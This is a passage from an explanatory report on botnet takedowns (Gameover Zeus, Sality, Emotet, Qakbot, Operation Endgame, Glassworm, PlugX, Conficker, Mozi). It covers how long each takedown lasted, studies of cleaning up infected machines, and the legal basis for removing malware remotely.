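Police took the operators' back-end servers offline as part of the same operation. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that this was meant to stop the operators from regaining control in the first few hours, when many bots still had genuine peers. Secrecy mattered for the same reason, and Andriesse says a leak from the security company McAfee almost ruined the attack.

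The defenders expected a counterattack like the one in 2012, but none came. They could not say exactly when they had won, because nobody could see the whole botnet and they had to infer success from the absence of any change. They now controlled the proxies, and the messages between bots and servers lacked authentication, so in principle they could have sent their own commands, but they did not uninstall the malware.

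Estimates of how many machines they had captured vary widely. CrowdStrike reported more than 2 million within days and called this a lower bound, Dell SecureWorks reported as many as one million, and Andriesse put the network at 200,000 bots. Andriesse's figure is for the network at one time, while Dell SecureWorks probably counted every machine infected over a longer period. CrowdStrike's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It may include some false identities that researchers had planted, although the company tried to filter them out.

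The investigators also traced the man they believed was in charge, Evgeniy Bogachev. The group ran an internal website where the people making fraudulent transfers coordinated with those managing the money mules. Someone had logged in as the site's chief administrator from an internet address that also appeared in the records of a personal account in Bogachev's name. US prosecutors filed criminal charges against him.

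Within two months a successor to Gameover Zeus was circulating, but it had no peer-to-peer capability. Whoever released it could evidently still produce malware, but had lost the old network and had to infect machines again. The new botnet was easier to attack because its bots could not fall back on one another if defenders took its servers or domains. The original network never recovered, and in 2018 Andriesse described it as down for good.

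### Kelihos and its replacements

Until 2017, whenever defenders took over Kelihos's bots, its operator remained free to build another botnet. In *Takedowns*, Bambenek counted about four attempts, one carried out live on stage at a conference, and reported that none had worked for more than a few days. Most used peer-list poisoning, to which Kelihos was especially vulnerable.

The poisoning seems to have worked, but the operator could abandon the captured bots and spread a new version to other machines. Andriesse called such botnets "disposable" and suggested going after the malware that installed them, such as Sality and Zeus, though these were much harder targets. Bambenek was harsher and thought one aim had been to carry out a takedown for its own sake.

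By 2017 Kelihos was in its fifth generation, which had been running since the summer of 2013 on an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 machines. That year, police arrested Pyotr Levashov, whom CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies as the main figure behind the botnet. Defenders then poisoned the peer lists, and 50,541 infected systems contacted a sinkhole that law enforcement had set up.

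CrowdStrike also names Levashov as the main figure behind Waledac and Storm. If that is right, he had run peer-to-peer botnets for about a decade, replacing them whenever researchers or police interfered.

### How CrowdStrike isolated Sality's bots

Rossow and colleagues, including Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, had called Sality "extremely resilient to sinkholing". When CrowdStrike took Sality from its operator on 31 August 2026, Werner, who had also worked on Operation Tovar, told Reuters that it was the company's most complex botnet takeover yet, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

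Sality's peer lists were difficult to alter because its bots checked their peers every 40 minutes, updated a reputation score for each, and let a new peer replace only a low-scoring one. But the scores measured only whether a machine answered correctly, so defenders could earn high scores too. In tests in 2012, Rossow and colleagues did this with sinkholes that followed the protocol strictly. Bots then passed the sinkholes' addresses on to many machines behind firewalls.

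The researchers found that they could cut a bot off from its genuine peers by sending forged messages that changed the port numbers it had stored for them, however high their scores. But this worked only on super peers, because outsiders could not send the messages to a bot behind a firewall. Bots behind firewalls would accept a sinkhole as a new peer but keep all their old ones, so they would still receive the operator's instructions.

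The 2026 operation overcame this obstacle. CrowdStrike invalidated the entries for genuine super peers during the bots' regular checks, then replaced them with sinkholes. It started with the super peers because the rest of the network communicated through them.

CrowdStrike could not contact machines behind firewalls from outside, so it had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole, which they sooner or later did as they worked through their peer lists. It then used that contact to remove the remaining genuine peers from their lists, though it has not published exactly how. After that, the firewalls also kept the operator from contacting those machines from outside.

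An operator under attack normally sends out an improved version of the malware, as Gameover Zeus's operators did repeatedly. Sality's operator could not easily do so, because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files. An updated version would have competed with the old one for the same files, and CrowdStrike argues that this would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it.

Something like this may already have happened. Sality had two separate networks, versions 3 and 4, which shared most of their code but used incompatible protocols and different signing keys. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how bots downloaded files, but version 3 kept running alongside it. In November 2012, a sensor logged only about a tenth as many addresses in version 4 as in version 3. Both networks were still running in 2026 with essentially the same weaknesses, and CrowdStrike had to take over both.

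Sality had no fallback domains, but its purpose was to install other malware, and Rossow and colleagues had warned that some of this malware might be able to reconnect the bots after a takedown. Bots also held lists of web addresses from which to download programs, and these lists would still work after the peer-to-peer network was gone. The Department of Justice and its partners therefore seized Sality-linked domains in the United States, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

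CrowdStrike says all the infected machines, more than 15,000 of them, now contact its sinkholes. Sality had been active for 23 years by then, and for the last eight it had mainly stolen cryptocurrency. When a victim copied a wallet address, Sality replaced it with the operator's own. CrowdStrike traced at least $150,000 in thefts, which is not much for eight years, but the botnet cost very little to run.

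The authorities announced no arrests. CrowdStrike believes the operator is based in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, but nobody has publicly identified them. The Record notes the operator may try to rebuild the botnet. They would have to infect new machines or find a way back to the old ones, but they presumably still have the malware's code and the keys used to sign its orders.

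## What did the 2021 Emotet operation do, and how long do coordinated takedowns last?

In January 2021 police in eight countries took over Emotet, a botnet that rented out access to its victims' computers. Emotet was not a peer-to-peer botnet, but it is relevant here because of the coordination needed to remove it. Police had to take over hundreds of servers in many countries at about the same time, and then used the botnet's own update system to remove the malware. The operation worked about as well as could be hoped, but Emotet returned in less than ten months.

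### Emotet's layers of servers

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing banking details. Its operators later turned it into a loader, malware used mainly to install other malware, and charged other criminals to use it. The groups behind the Ryuk ransomware and TrickBot, another botnet that began with bank fraud, both benefited, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint announcement with Europol.

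The bots communicated with their operators through three tiers of servers, according to an agent's sworn statement in the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The first tier consisted mostly of web servers whose owners didn't know they had been hacked. The first tier forwarded messages to a second, which the operators rented, and the second forwarded them to a third, which held the operators' control panels. Each bot carried the addresses of dozens of first-tier servers and tried them in turn roughly every fifteen minutes.

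Some infected computers also acted as relays. The operators sent selected bots an extra module that tried to make the victim's router accept outside connections, so that other bots could reach the first tier through that computer. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of a large network company, reported in *Emotet Illuminated* that 208 of the 310 command addresses it confirmed in May 2019 belonged to infected computers. These relays stayed in use for an average of 17 days, compared with 38 for the hacked web servers.

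Emotet's operators chose the relays and gave every bot its list of addresses, and all the traffic ended up at a few machines. The bots did not find one another or spread orders among themselves, so Emotet was only a little like Storm or Gameover Zeus, despite its relays. In 2019 it consisted of two separate networks, and each typically had only one second-tier server, without which its relays would have been useless.

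Emotet was still hard to take down piecemeal. A bot needed only one working address to receive a new list, and the operators changed the active addresses throughout the day. If police in one country had seized the servers there, the operators could have used the remaining servers to direct the bots to new ones. Defenders face a similar problem when they poison peer lists, because a bot with one genuine entry left can use it to reconnect to the botnet.

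### January 2021

In the last week of January 2021, authorities took control of Emotet's infrastructure of several hundred servers around the world and redirected victims' machines to servers run by police. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation. Eurojust lists the participating countries as the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds Sweden.

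Police had gained access to some second- and third-tier servers, so they could send the bots commands, which is usually impossible in a peer-to-peer botnet. From about 26 January, a police force outside the United States replaced the Emotet program on servers in its own country with a file it had written. Bots downloaded this file as a routine update. It gave them new encryption keys and replaced the operators' server list with a list of police servers, which recorded the addresses of infected machines but passed nothing on.

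The police file also contained an uninstaller, set to run on 25 April 2021. Hasherezade and Segura of the security company Malwarebytes analysed the file and found that if a bot ran it before that date, Emotet remained installed. The delay gave police about three months to gather evidence and identify victims. On 25 April, the uninstaller removed the entries that made Windows start Emotet. It failed to move the program itself to a temporary folder, according to an analysis quoted in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, so the file stayed on the disk but Windows no longer started it.

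How many machines the file reached is less clear. Investigators had found about 1.6 million addresses of computers that were infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021, over 45,000 of them in the United States. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get the police file. By 19 February only about 2,000 American computers had received it, and the FBI asked a court for another two weeks. German police said in April that they had redirected Emotet on more than 50,000 systems. That is about 3 percent of 1.6 million, which understates their reach because the 1.6 million addresses were counted over almost ten months, during which many owners would have cleaned or replaced their machines and some machines would have changed address.

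The file did not remove the other malware that Emotet had installed, so a company with ransomware or a password stealer on its network still had it on 26 April. Police left its removal to the victims and national response teams.

Ukrainian police also identified two Ukrainian suspects and released a video of officers raiding a home, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that police apprehended two people who deployed and managed Emotet's servers. Police also looked for the operators' backups. One participant in the operation told *WIRED*, "We took all of them", and predicted that recovery would be very hard, as quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

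### The return through TrickBot

On the evening of Sunday 14 November 2021, copies of TrickBot monitored by the German security company G DATA tried to download a file that the company's systems identified as Emotet. Because Emotet had been taken down, analysts checked the result by hand. The traffic and the way the code was disguised closely resembled the old Emotet, though the encryption was different. Somebody had compiled the program little more than half an hour before it went out, according to cyber.wtf (2021), the blog of a G DATA subsidiary. Emails carrying the new version appeared the next day. Until then, Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, had seen no new Emotet since the weeks after the takedown, when a few leftover messages were still going out.

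G DATA (2021) judged that the takedown had apparently destroyed Emotet's own botnet for good and that the new version of Emotet was using TrickBot's infrastructure. For years Emotet had installed TrickBot, and in a single month of 2019 Black Lotus Labs found more than 17,000 addresses in contact with the command servers of both. Now TrickBot installed Emotet, so Emotet's operators could start again on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

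TrickBot was therefore the most important thing that the January operation left alone. Microsoft had announced a takedown of TrickBot in October 2020, but TrickBot was active again by July 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2021). The January operation also didn't catch Emotet's developers, who evidently still had their code, with or without the backups. Emotet's customers stayed in business too, and for a while they used other loaders, such as BazarLoader and IcedID. Boyarchuk and colleagues report a widespread belief that members of the Conti ransomware gang pushed for Emotet's return.

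Emotet was slow to rebuild, and its recovery is one of the few that somebody has measured. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) shows that the new command servers were running steadily from November 2021, but that the number of bots barely grew until the middle of January 2022, almost a year after the takedown. By early March the researchers had counted a cumulative total of about 130,000 bots in 179 countries over nearly four months, but the daily numbers were still below the 40,000 they had seen in 2019. The daily numbers also fluctuated a great deal. Soon after 4 March the count dropped to 2,855 bots, then recovered to 6,435. None of the new bots seemed to be working as relays.

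Emotet's next long silence began in April 2023 and had little to do with the police. Emotet's emails had carried Word and Excel documents containing macros, small programs that run inside a document, and relied on recipients allowing them to run. In July 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in documents from the internet, and new infections fell sharply, according to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), published by the security company ESET. The operators tried other kinds of file and ran three campaigns in March 2023, the first of which still used macros, although most recipients could no longer run them. ESET reported no further activity from early April until it published its account in July. It thought the operators had most likely failed to find an equally effective way to infect computers, although it had also heard rumours that they had sold part or all of the botnet.

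### Qakbot

Qakbot was another loader for ransomware gangs, and the operation against it in August 2023 followed a similar plan. The FBI got into its infrastructure, identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, and redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the bots a command to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists actions in the United States and six European countries and the seizure of $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The Record reported that officials would not say whether they had arrested anyone.

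The uninstaller had reached tens of thousands of computers by the day of the announcement, according to Krebs on Security (2023). As with Emotet, police reached far fewer machines than they had identified.

The people who spread Qakbot kept sending phishing emails after the takedown. Their campaign, which delivered ransomware and a remote-access program, began early that August, before the seizure, and was still running in October. Researchers at Cisco Talos linked the emails to Qakbot's affiliates through identifying data left in the attached files. They concluded that police had probably seized only the command servers and not the systems for sending spam. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* reports that Qakbot itself reappeared on 11 December, about three and a half months after the takedown, in a small campaign spotted by Microsoft.

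In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, the man they believe led the Qakbot group. They allege that after losing the botnet, he and others switched to "spam bomb" attacks, in which they tricked employees into granting access to company systems, and continued these until at least January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, Gallyamov is probably in Russia and is not in custody. By May 2025 the authorities had seized more than $24 million in cryptocurrency from him. Losing that money must have hurt, but if the allegations are right, the group could make money from ransomware without a botnet.

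### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, is an attempt to deal with this problem through repeated takedowns. Every few months, police forces and companies in several countries plan a week of action against the malware that ransomware gangs use to first get into a network. The first phase seized more than 100 servers used by TrickBot, Bumblebee, IcedID and other malware, according to MalwareTips' *US indicts leader of Qakbot botnet linked to ransomware attacks*.

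A year later, the second phase took more than 300 servers and over €3 million in cryptocurrency. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) also reports international arrest warrants against 20 people, though warrants have little effect on people who stay in countries that won't enforce them. The targets were partly a result of the first phase; Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* describes them as new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns. TrickBot and Bumblebee were targeted again, and Qakbot was also a target.

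The third phase, in November 2025, took down 1,025 servers, the most of any phase. Police searched 11 places, nine of them in the Netherlands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports the arrest in Greece of the suspected main operator of VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot, one of the targets in May, had resurfaced by then.

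There have been two rounds in 2026. In June the authorities took down 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to SocGholish, Amadey and the password stealer StealC (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026), and seized €41 million in cryptocurrency (Piracy Monitor, *Europol coordinates law enforcement action, downing three malware botnets*). The latest round, reported on 12 November, involved nine countries (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026). It targeted Gootloader, the remote-access program CastleRAT, and StealC again. Europol announced no arrests (VPNLab, *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*, 2026).

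StealC accounted for 102 of the 235 servers in the November round, less than five months after the first action against it. Police may have missed some of them in June, or the criminals may have rented new ones since. Operation Endgame's site describes the November work only as a continuation of June's efforts.

The results are hard to judge because the announcements mostly count servers and domains, which criminals can rent again within days. A count of infected machines before and after each phase, like the one Black Lotus Labs made for Emotet, would be much more informative. The Gootloader action took down just 14 servers, but its results are more persuasive because police and their partners also cleaned 681 hacked websites that had been infecting visitors.

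### Why Glassworm's four channels had to go at once

Glassworm had been infecting software developers' computers since at least early 2025. Its operators hid it in code-editor add-ons and shared code packages. They also used passwords stolen from victims to plant it in more than 300 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 26 May 2026, at 14:00 UTC, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut the operators off from the infected computers.

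The bots had four channels, which CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes. One was a set of ordinary rented servers that delivered the malware's programs. The other three told the bots where to find servers or what settings to use:

- Solana, a public blockchain, where the operators put server addresses in the memo field of transactions. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers hold and that is designed so nobody can delete an entry.
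- BitTorrent's distributed hash table, a shared directory of the kind that Storm used, where the bots looked up configuration data.
- Google Calendar, where the titles of public events contained part of a server's address in encoded form.

The defenders had to close all four channels before the operators could react, because the operators could have used any one left open to restore the others. If defenders had taken only the rented servers, the operators could have rented new ones and posted the addresses on the blockchain, where the bots would have found them automatically. If defenders had blocked only the blockchain, the directory and the calendar, bots still in touch with a server could have received an update with new places to look.

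Some of the four channels were easier to close than others. Google could remove a calendar event, and a hosting company could switch off a server, but nobody has that kind of control over Solana or BitTorrent's directory. The BitTorrent entries were also harder to falsify than Storm's. Anyone could publish under Storm's keys, but Glassworm's bots looked up data tied to public keys built into the malware, and normally only the holder of the matching private key can change such an entry. CrowdStrike did not explain in its announcement how it got round this, or what it did about the blockchain. It said that every infected machine now contacts a harmless address that CrowdStrike runs, which companies can look for in their network logs.

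CrowdStrike presents the takedown as proof that precise technical strikes can cripple a criminal operation without years of legal proceedings. The takedown may have crippled this one, but its operators may be able to rebuild. CrowdStrike believes they are probably in Russia and mentions no arrests. They had already spent more than a year moving to new programming languages and new places to hide their code, and they may still have passwords stolen from developers, which would give them a head start on a second botnet. CrowdStrike's account covers only the day of the takedown, so it doesn't show whether they have tried to build one.

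### What separates lasting takedowns from brief ones

In each of the five cases below, the next reported activity came less than ten months after the takedown. For DanaBot and StealC, the date is that of the report, so activity may have resumed earlier.

| Malware | Takedown | Next reported activity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Active again in July 2021 | About 9 months |
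| Emotet | January 2021 | New botnet started through TrickBot, November 2021 | 9½ months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Small email campaign, December 2023 | 3½ months |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | Resurfaced by November 2025 | 6 months or less |
| StealC | June 2026 | Police took down 102 more servers in November 2026 | Under 5 months |

These gaps measure different things. Emotet came back as a working botnet, while Qakbot came back as a handful of emails to hotels, and the people behind it had apparently never stopped. The table also leaves out malware that never returned, because continued silence doesn't make news. Some takedowns do better, as with Gameover Zeus, whose original network never recovered after Operation Tovar in 2014.

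Striking all parts of a botnet at once seems to determine whether a takedown works at all, more than how long it lasts. Partial attacks on Gameover Zeus failed, while Emotet and Qakbot both came back after well-coordinated operations. Simultaneity still has the clearest logic of the possible explanations for a lasting takedown.

Losing the infected machines seems to set an operator back a lot. Emotet's operators kept their code, their experience and an ally with a botnet, but they still took about a year to gather a sizeable number of bots. The setback is smaller if operators can buy or borrow access to computers that other criminals have infected. This makes a good case for Endgame's approach of hitting several loaders in the same week, so that none of them can be used to rebuild the others, although TrickBot and Bumblebee still needed a second round.

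Arrests ought to matter most, since each of these botnets had people who could build another. Kelihos is the best example, but police arrested its operator in the same 2017 operation in which defenders took control of its bots, so it is impossible to separate the two effects. It also matters who is arrested. The two suspects in Ukraine reportedly maintained Emotet's servers, and others carried on without them. The alleged leader of Qakbot and the probable operators of Glassworm are in or near Russia, where Western police cannot reach them.

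The evidence for all this is thin. There are fewer than eight well-documented cases, while the three yes-or-no factors (arrest of the leader, simultaneous action and loss of the infected machines) can combine in eight ways. Other things also changed at the same time. Microsoft's change to Office, for example, explains Emotet's decline after 2022 much better than police action does. Emotet also went quiet in the summer of 2019 without a takedown, and came back with an additional network. Some of the inactivity after a takedown may therefore be a break that the operators would have taken anyway.

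## What happens to infected machines after the operator is cut off?

The malware stays on each machine until someone removes it or replaces the machine, and malware that spreads by itself can keep infecting new ones for years. Owners have to remove the malware themselves unless police send a removal command to their computers.

### A worm that its operators abandoned

PlugX is a remote-control program that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used for more than 15 years. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda released a version that copies itself onto USB flash drives, probably to steal files from networks with no internet connection. Someone who opens an infected drive sees a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking it shows the files they expected but also installs PlugX, which then checks every 30 seconds for other drives to infect, according to SecurityWeek.

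The PlugX worm spread so widely that its operators probably could no longer manage it, and they gave up their server. In September 2023 researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, took over the server's old IP address for $7. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that the server's old address then received about 1,000 requests a second. More than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted it in six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

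Nobody knows how many computers that represents, because this version of PlugX, unlike Gameover Zeus, doesn't give each infected machine a lasting identifier. Sekoia also reported 20,000 new infections a day, but many of these were probably old infections whose IP address had changed. At that rate, the daily total would have doubled in five days unless owners were cleaning machines just as fast.

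An abandoned botnet is dangerous mainly because somebody else can take control of it. Sekoia happened to be the first to take over the address that machines infected with PlugX were still contacting. PlugX did not check signatures on its commands, so anyone else who took over that address could have run programs on all those machines.

### How quickly infections fade

The best measurements of what happens to infected machines after the operator is cut off come from Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008. Its bots used a domain generation algorithm, and within a few months a coalition of companies and researchers had registered or blocked nearly all the domains. In March 2009, after the defenders made two small mistakes, the operators regained control of part of the botnet. They used it to sell fake antivirus software, then largely abandoned it.

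*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied the sinkhole's logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The operators had gone and Microsoft had long ago fixed the flaw, so later changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflect how quickly people cleaned or replaced their computers. The researchers counted the IP addresses that appeared each hour. Longer periods would have distorted comparisons between countries, because a German home connection typically changed its address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months.

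Conficker went on growing until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after the defenders had cut off most of it. By then it had probably run out of unprotected machines. In each country it then shrank by a roughly constant percentage, which the researchers modelled as exponential decay:

*bots(t) = H × e^(−γt)*

Here *H* is the number of bots at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then, and *γ* is the rate of decline. The median *γ* across countries was 0.009, which means the number of bots fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent, a year. At that rate, half the bots remain after about 77 weeks, and removing 90 percent takes almost five years. The decline was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and just over 50 percent in the fastest. Six years after the takedown, nearly a million machines still had Conficker.

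Several governments and industry groups had set up national programmes to speed up cleanup. Germany's botfrei, which opened in 2010 with some government money, identified infected computers, informed their owners through internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes. Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly infections declined in countries with and without a programme and found no significant difference (p = 0.54).

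This disappointing result doesn't prove the programmes were useless. Only a handful of the 62 countries had one, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German programme also said much of the country's work on Conficker came before the programme opened. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to internet providers, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had an operator. If so, the programmes failed at the step of contacting customers.

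Differences between countries in Conficker's peak infection levels were much easier to explain. After allowing for general technological development, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with little. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable the copy. The researchers conclude that automatic updates and removal tools that need no action from the owner are among the strongest defences. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did, so its victims seem to have been slower than average to replace their computers.

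Providers that ignored Conficker were probably making a mistake, because a machine that still has it is often open to other malware too. Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses recorded by the Conficker and Gameover Zeus sinkholes over six weeks in late 2014, and about 15 percent of the Gameover Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent. Either figure is high for two infections that each affected only a small share of internet users.

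### Getting a warning to the owner

A sinkhole records the address of each machine that contacts it, but not the machine's owner. The Shadowserver Foundation therefore sends free nightly reports to internet providers, hosting companies and the national teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. Each report lists the infected machines on the recipient's own networks. An internet provider can look up which customer was using an address at a given time and contact them.

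After Operation Tovar in 2014, these reports showed whether a machine had contacted the Gameover Zeus sinkholes as a peer, through the proxies or through a fallback domain. Shadowserver also ran a web page where people could check their own computers. It has since passed on details of PlugX infections, according to Senki's *PlugX Infections*. The Record reports that Shadowserver is now using the same route to reach the owners of machines in the Sality sinkhole.

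Warnings can fail to get through at every step. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider with several million customers to measure what happened after it received Shadowserver's reports. They studied Mirai, malware that infects routers, cameras and other household devices. The researchers monitored a block of unused internet addresses and saw infected devices scanning it from about 150 of the provider's addresses a day. Shadowserver's reports listed only around a tenth of these, so the provider had no reason to contact most of the affected customers.

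The researchers ran a randomised trial from November 2017 to April 2018 with the infected customers the provider knew about. The provider quarantined some customers, emailed others, and told the rest nothing for 14 days. Quarantine blocked all but 41 domains, which included online banking, virus-removal tools and a forum for elderly people. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could leave quarantine by filling in a form saying what they had done, but lost this option if the infection kept coming back.

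| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and a notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection was gone and did not return within 21 days. Quarantine clearly helped, but emails made no detectable difference. Each group had only about 40 customers, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from email, but there was no sign of a large one.

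Surprisingly, 74 percent of the customers who were told nothing still got rid of Mirai. Mirai generally doesn't survive a restart, so they may have removed it by unplugging the device. The trial is therefore a limited guide to PlugX, Sality and Conficker, which survive restarts. Owners of Conficker machines took well over two years to clear the same share of infections. Mirai infections also lasted longer among the provider's business customers, who probably restart their devices less often, and only 58 percent of them were clean after two weeks.

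A restart removes Mirai but leaves the device as vulnerable as before, and in the laboratory the researchers saw devices reinfected within minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017 were infected again over the following five months. Çetin and colleagues did not find a satisfactory explanation. Many customers had even tried the wrong remedy, such as running antivirus software on a PC to clean a camera.

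Quarantine is hard to ignore, so it would probably work against other malware. But the provider has to pay for the system and deal with annoyed customers, while much of the benefit goes to strangers the infected devices would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers will adopt quarantine without stronger incentives.

### Commands that stop or remove the malware

If bots accept commands from defenders, the defenders can bypass the infected machines' owners. The first large American attempt at this was against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. In April 2011 the authorities seized its 29 domain names and five command servers and replaced the servers with their own. Coreflood's old design did not check who had sent a command, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011), so the substitute servers could tell the bots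 to stop running.

The stop command didn't remove Coreflood, and eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* explains that the servers had to resend the command every time a computer restarted. But Coreflood had stayed ahead of antivirus software by updating itself regularly, which it couldn't do while stopped. The US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports that the American part of the botnet soon shrank by nearly 90 percent. It credits antivirus software, which could now catch up, and warnings from the FBI and internet providers. One hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers could repair them without also having to stop an ongoing theft of data.

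The FBI later sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 identifiable victims who had agreed in writing, and none reported any problems, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The FBI then switched off the substitute server. Coreflood started running again on the computers that still had it, but its operators could not reach them without the seized domains.

PlugX could also receive a removal command, and Sekoia found two ways to send one. The first triggered a self-delete function already in the malware. The sinkhole could send the same single reply to every computer, but infected flash drives stayed infected and could bring the worm back. The second sent a small program that also cleaned any drive plugged in at the time and restored the owner's files to their original place. This was more thorough but also more intrusive, because it moved and deleted files on the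 drive. Neither method could reach unplugged drives or offline computers, and PlugX had been designed to infect offline computers. Aimé and Meslay therefore consider the worm almost impossible to stop.

Most modern botnets would ignore a command from a defender because it lacks the operator's signature. Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders that first appeared in 2019, shows what someone with the operator's signing key can do. In August 2023 its activity collapsed, first in India and a week later in China. Researchers at ESET, writing in WeLiveSecurity, traced this to a message that someone had sent to the bots eight times, telling them to download an update. The update shut down the original malware, took its place on the device, switched off some services and blocked access to several ports.

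The bots accepted the message because it was signed with Mozi's private key. The update also shared code with the original malware. ESET therefore suggested that the sender could have been either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. China had arrested the creators in 2021, according to The Record, which makes the second possibility easier to believe. But the arrests don't show who had the key two years later, and nobody has claimed responsibility.

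Without the key, a defender could only have cut the bots off, as CrowdStrike did with Sality's. Even with the key, the shutdown did not last. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of 12,501 devices infected with Mozi a day over ten months of monitoring in 2025. Earlier researchers had counted about 17,000 a day in 2022, before the shutdown. Because the methods differ, the two counts can't be used to calculate how much of the botnet the update removed, but plenty of the original malware clearly survived or came back. Every bot carries a copy of the malware and can pass it on, so any that missed the update could start the spread again.

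Nobody seems to be running the botnet. Mohammed and colleagues saw the same five sets of instructions circulating throughout their study, no new versions of the malware, and no attacks on flaws newer than 2022. Half the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but new ones replaced them at about the same rate. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because old, vulnerable equipment had come online there. A small number of long-lived bots keep the network connected. Only 83 stayed active throughout the researchers' mapping, and 71 percent of the others had listed at least one of them as a peer.

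Whoever has the key could still use these bots. The researchers suggest poisoning the peer lists. They also point out that an abandoned botnet is a good place to test takedown methods because no operator will interfere.

### Who may change a stranger's computer?

Breaking into a computer is generally a crime, even to clean it, so police need a legal basis for sending removal commands. To stop the Coreflood botnet, the US government filed a civil lawsuit against 13 unnamed defendants. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let the government answer signals from infected computers in the United States and tell the malware to stop. *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* said that officials would not look at anything stored on the computers, and that owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running.

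The main American legal power to access infected machines remotely now comes from Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Federal judges could once authorise searches only in their own districts, with a few exceptions, so a botnet spread across the country might have required dozens of warrants. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. The Justice Department used the new rule against Kelihos in April 2017, with a warrant from a court in Alaska. The warrant allowed the government to redirect the bots to a substitute server and record their addresses so that internet providers could help the victims, but it did not lead to the malware being removed.

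The PlugX operation went further, deleting the malware from infected machines. From August 2024, a court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants allowing the FBI to do this on American computers, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the malware was deleted from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the PlugX server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). Part of the difference is probably due to computers changing IP addresses. Rule 41 covers searching for information and seizing or copying it, so it permits deletion only if a court treats deletion as a kind of seizure.

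The Paris prosecutor's office supervised the PlugX operation in France, and a cyber unit of the Gendarmerie, a national police force, carried it out with Sekoia. Courthouse News reports that French police had control of the server by July 2024. Sekoia had proposed what it called "sovereign disinfection", in which each country decides what happens to the computers on its own networks. The company built a website where officials could see the infections in their country and choose which networks to clean.

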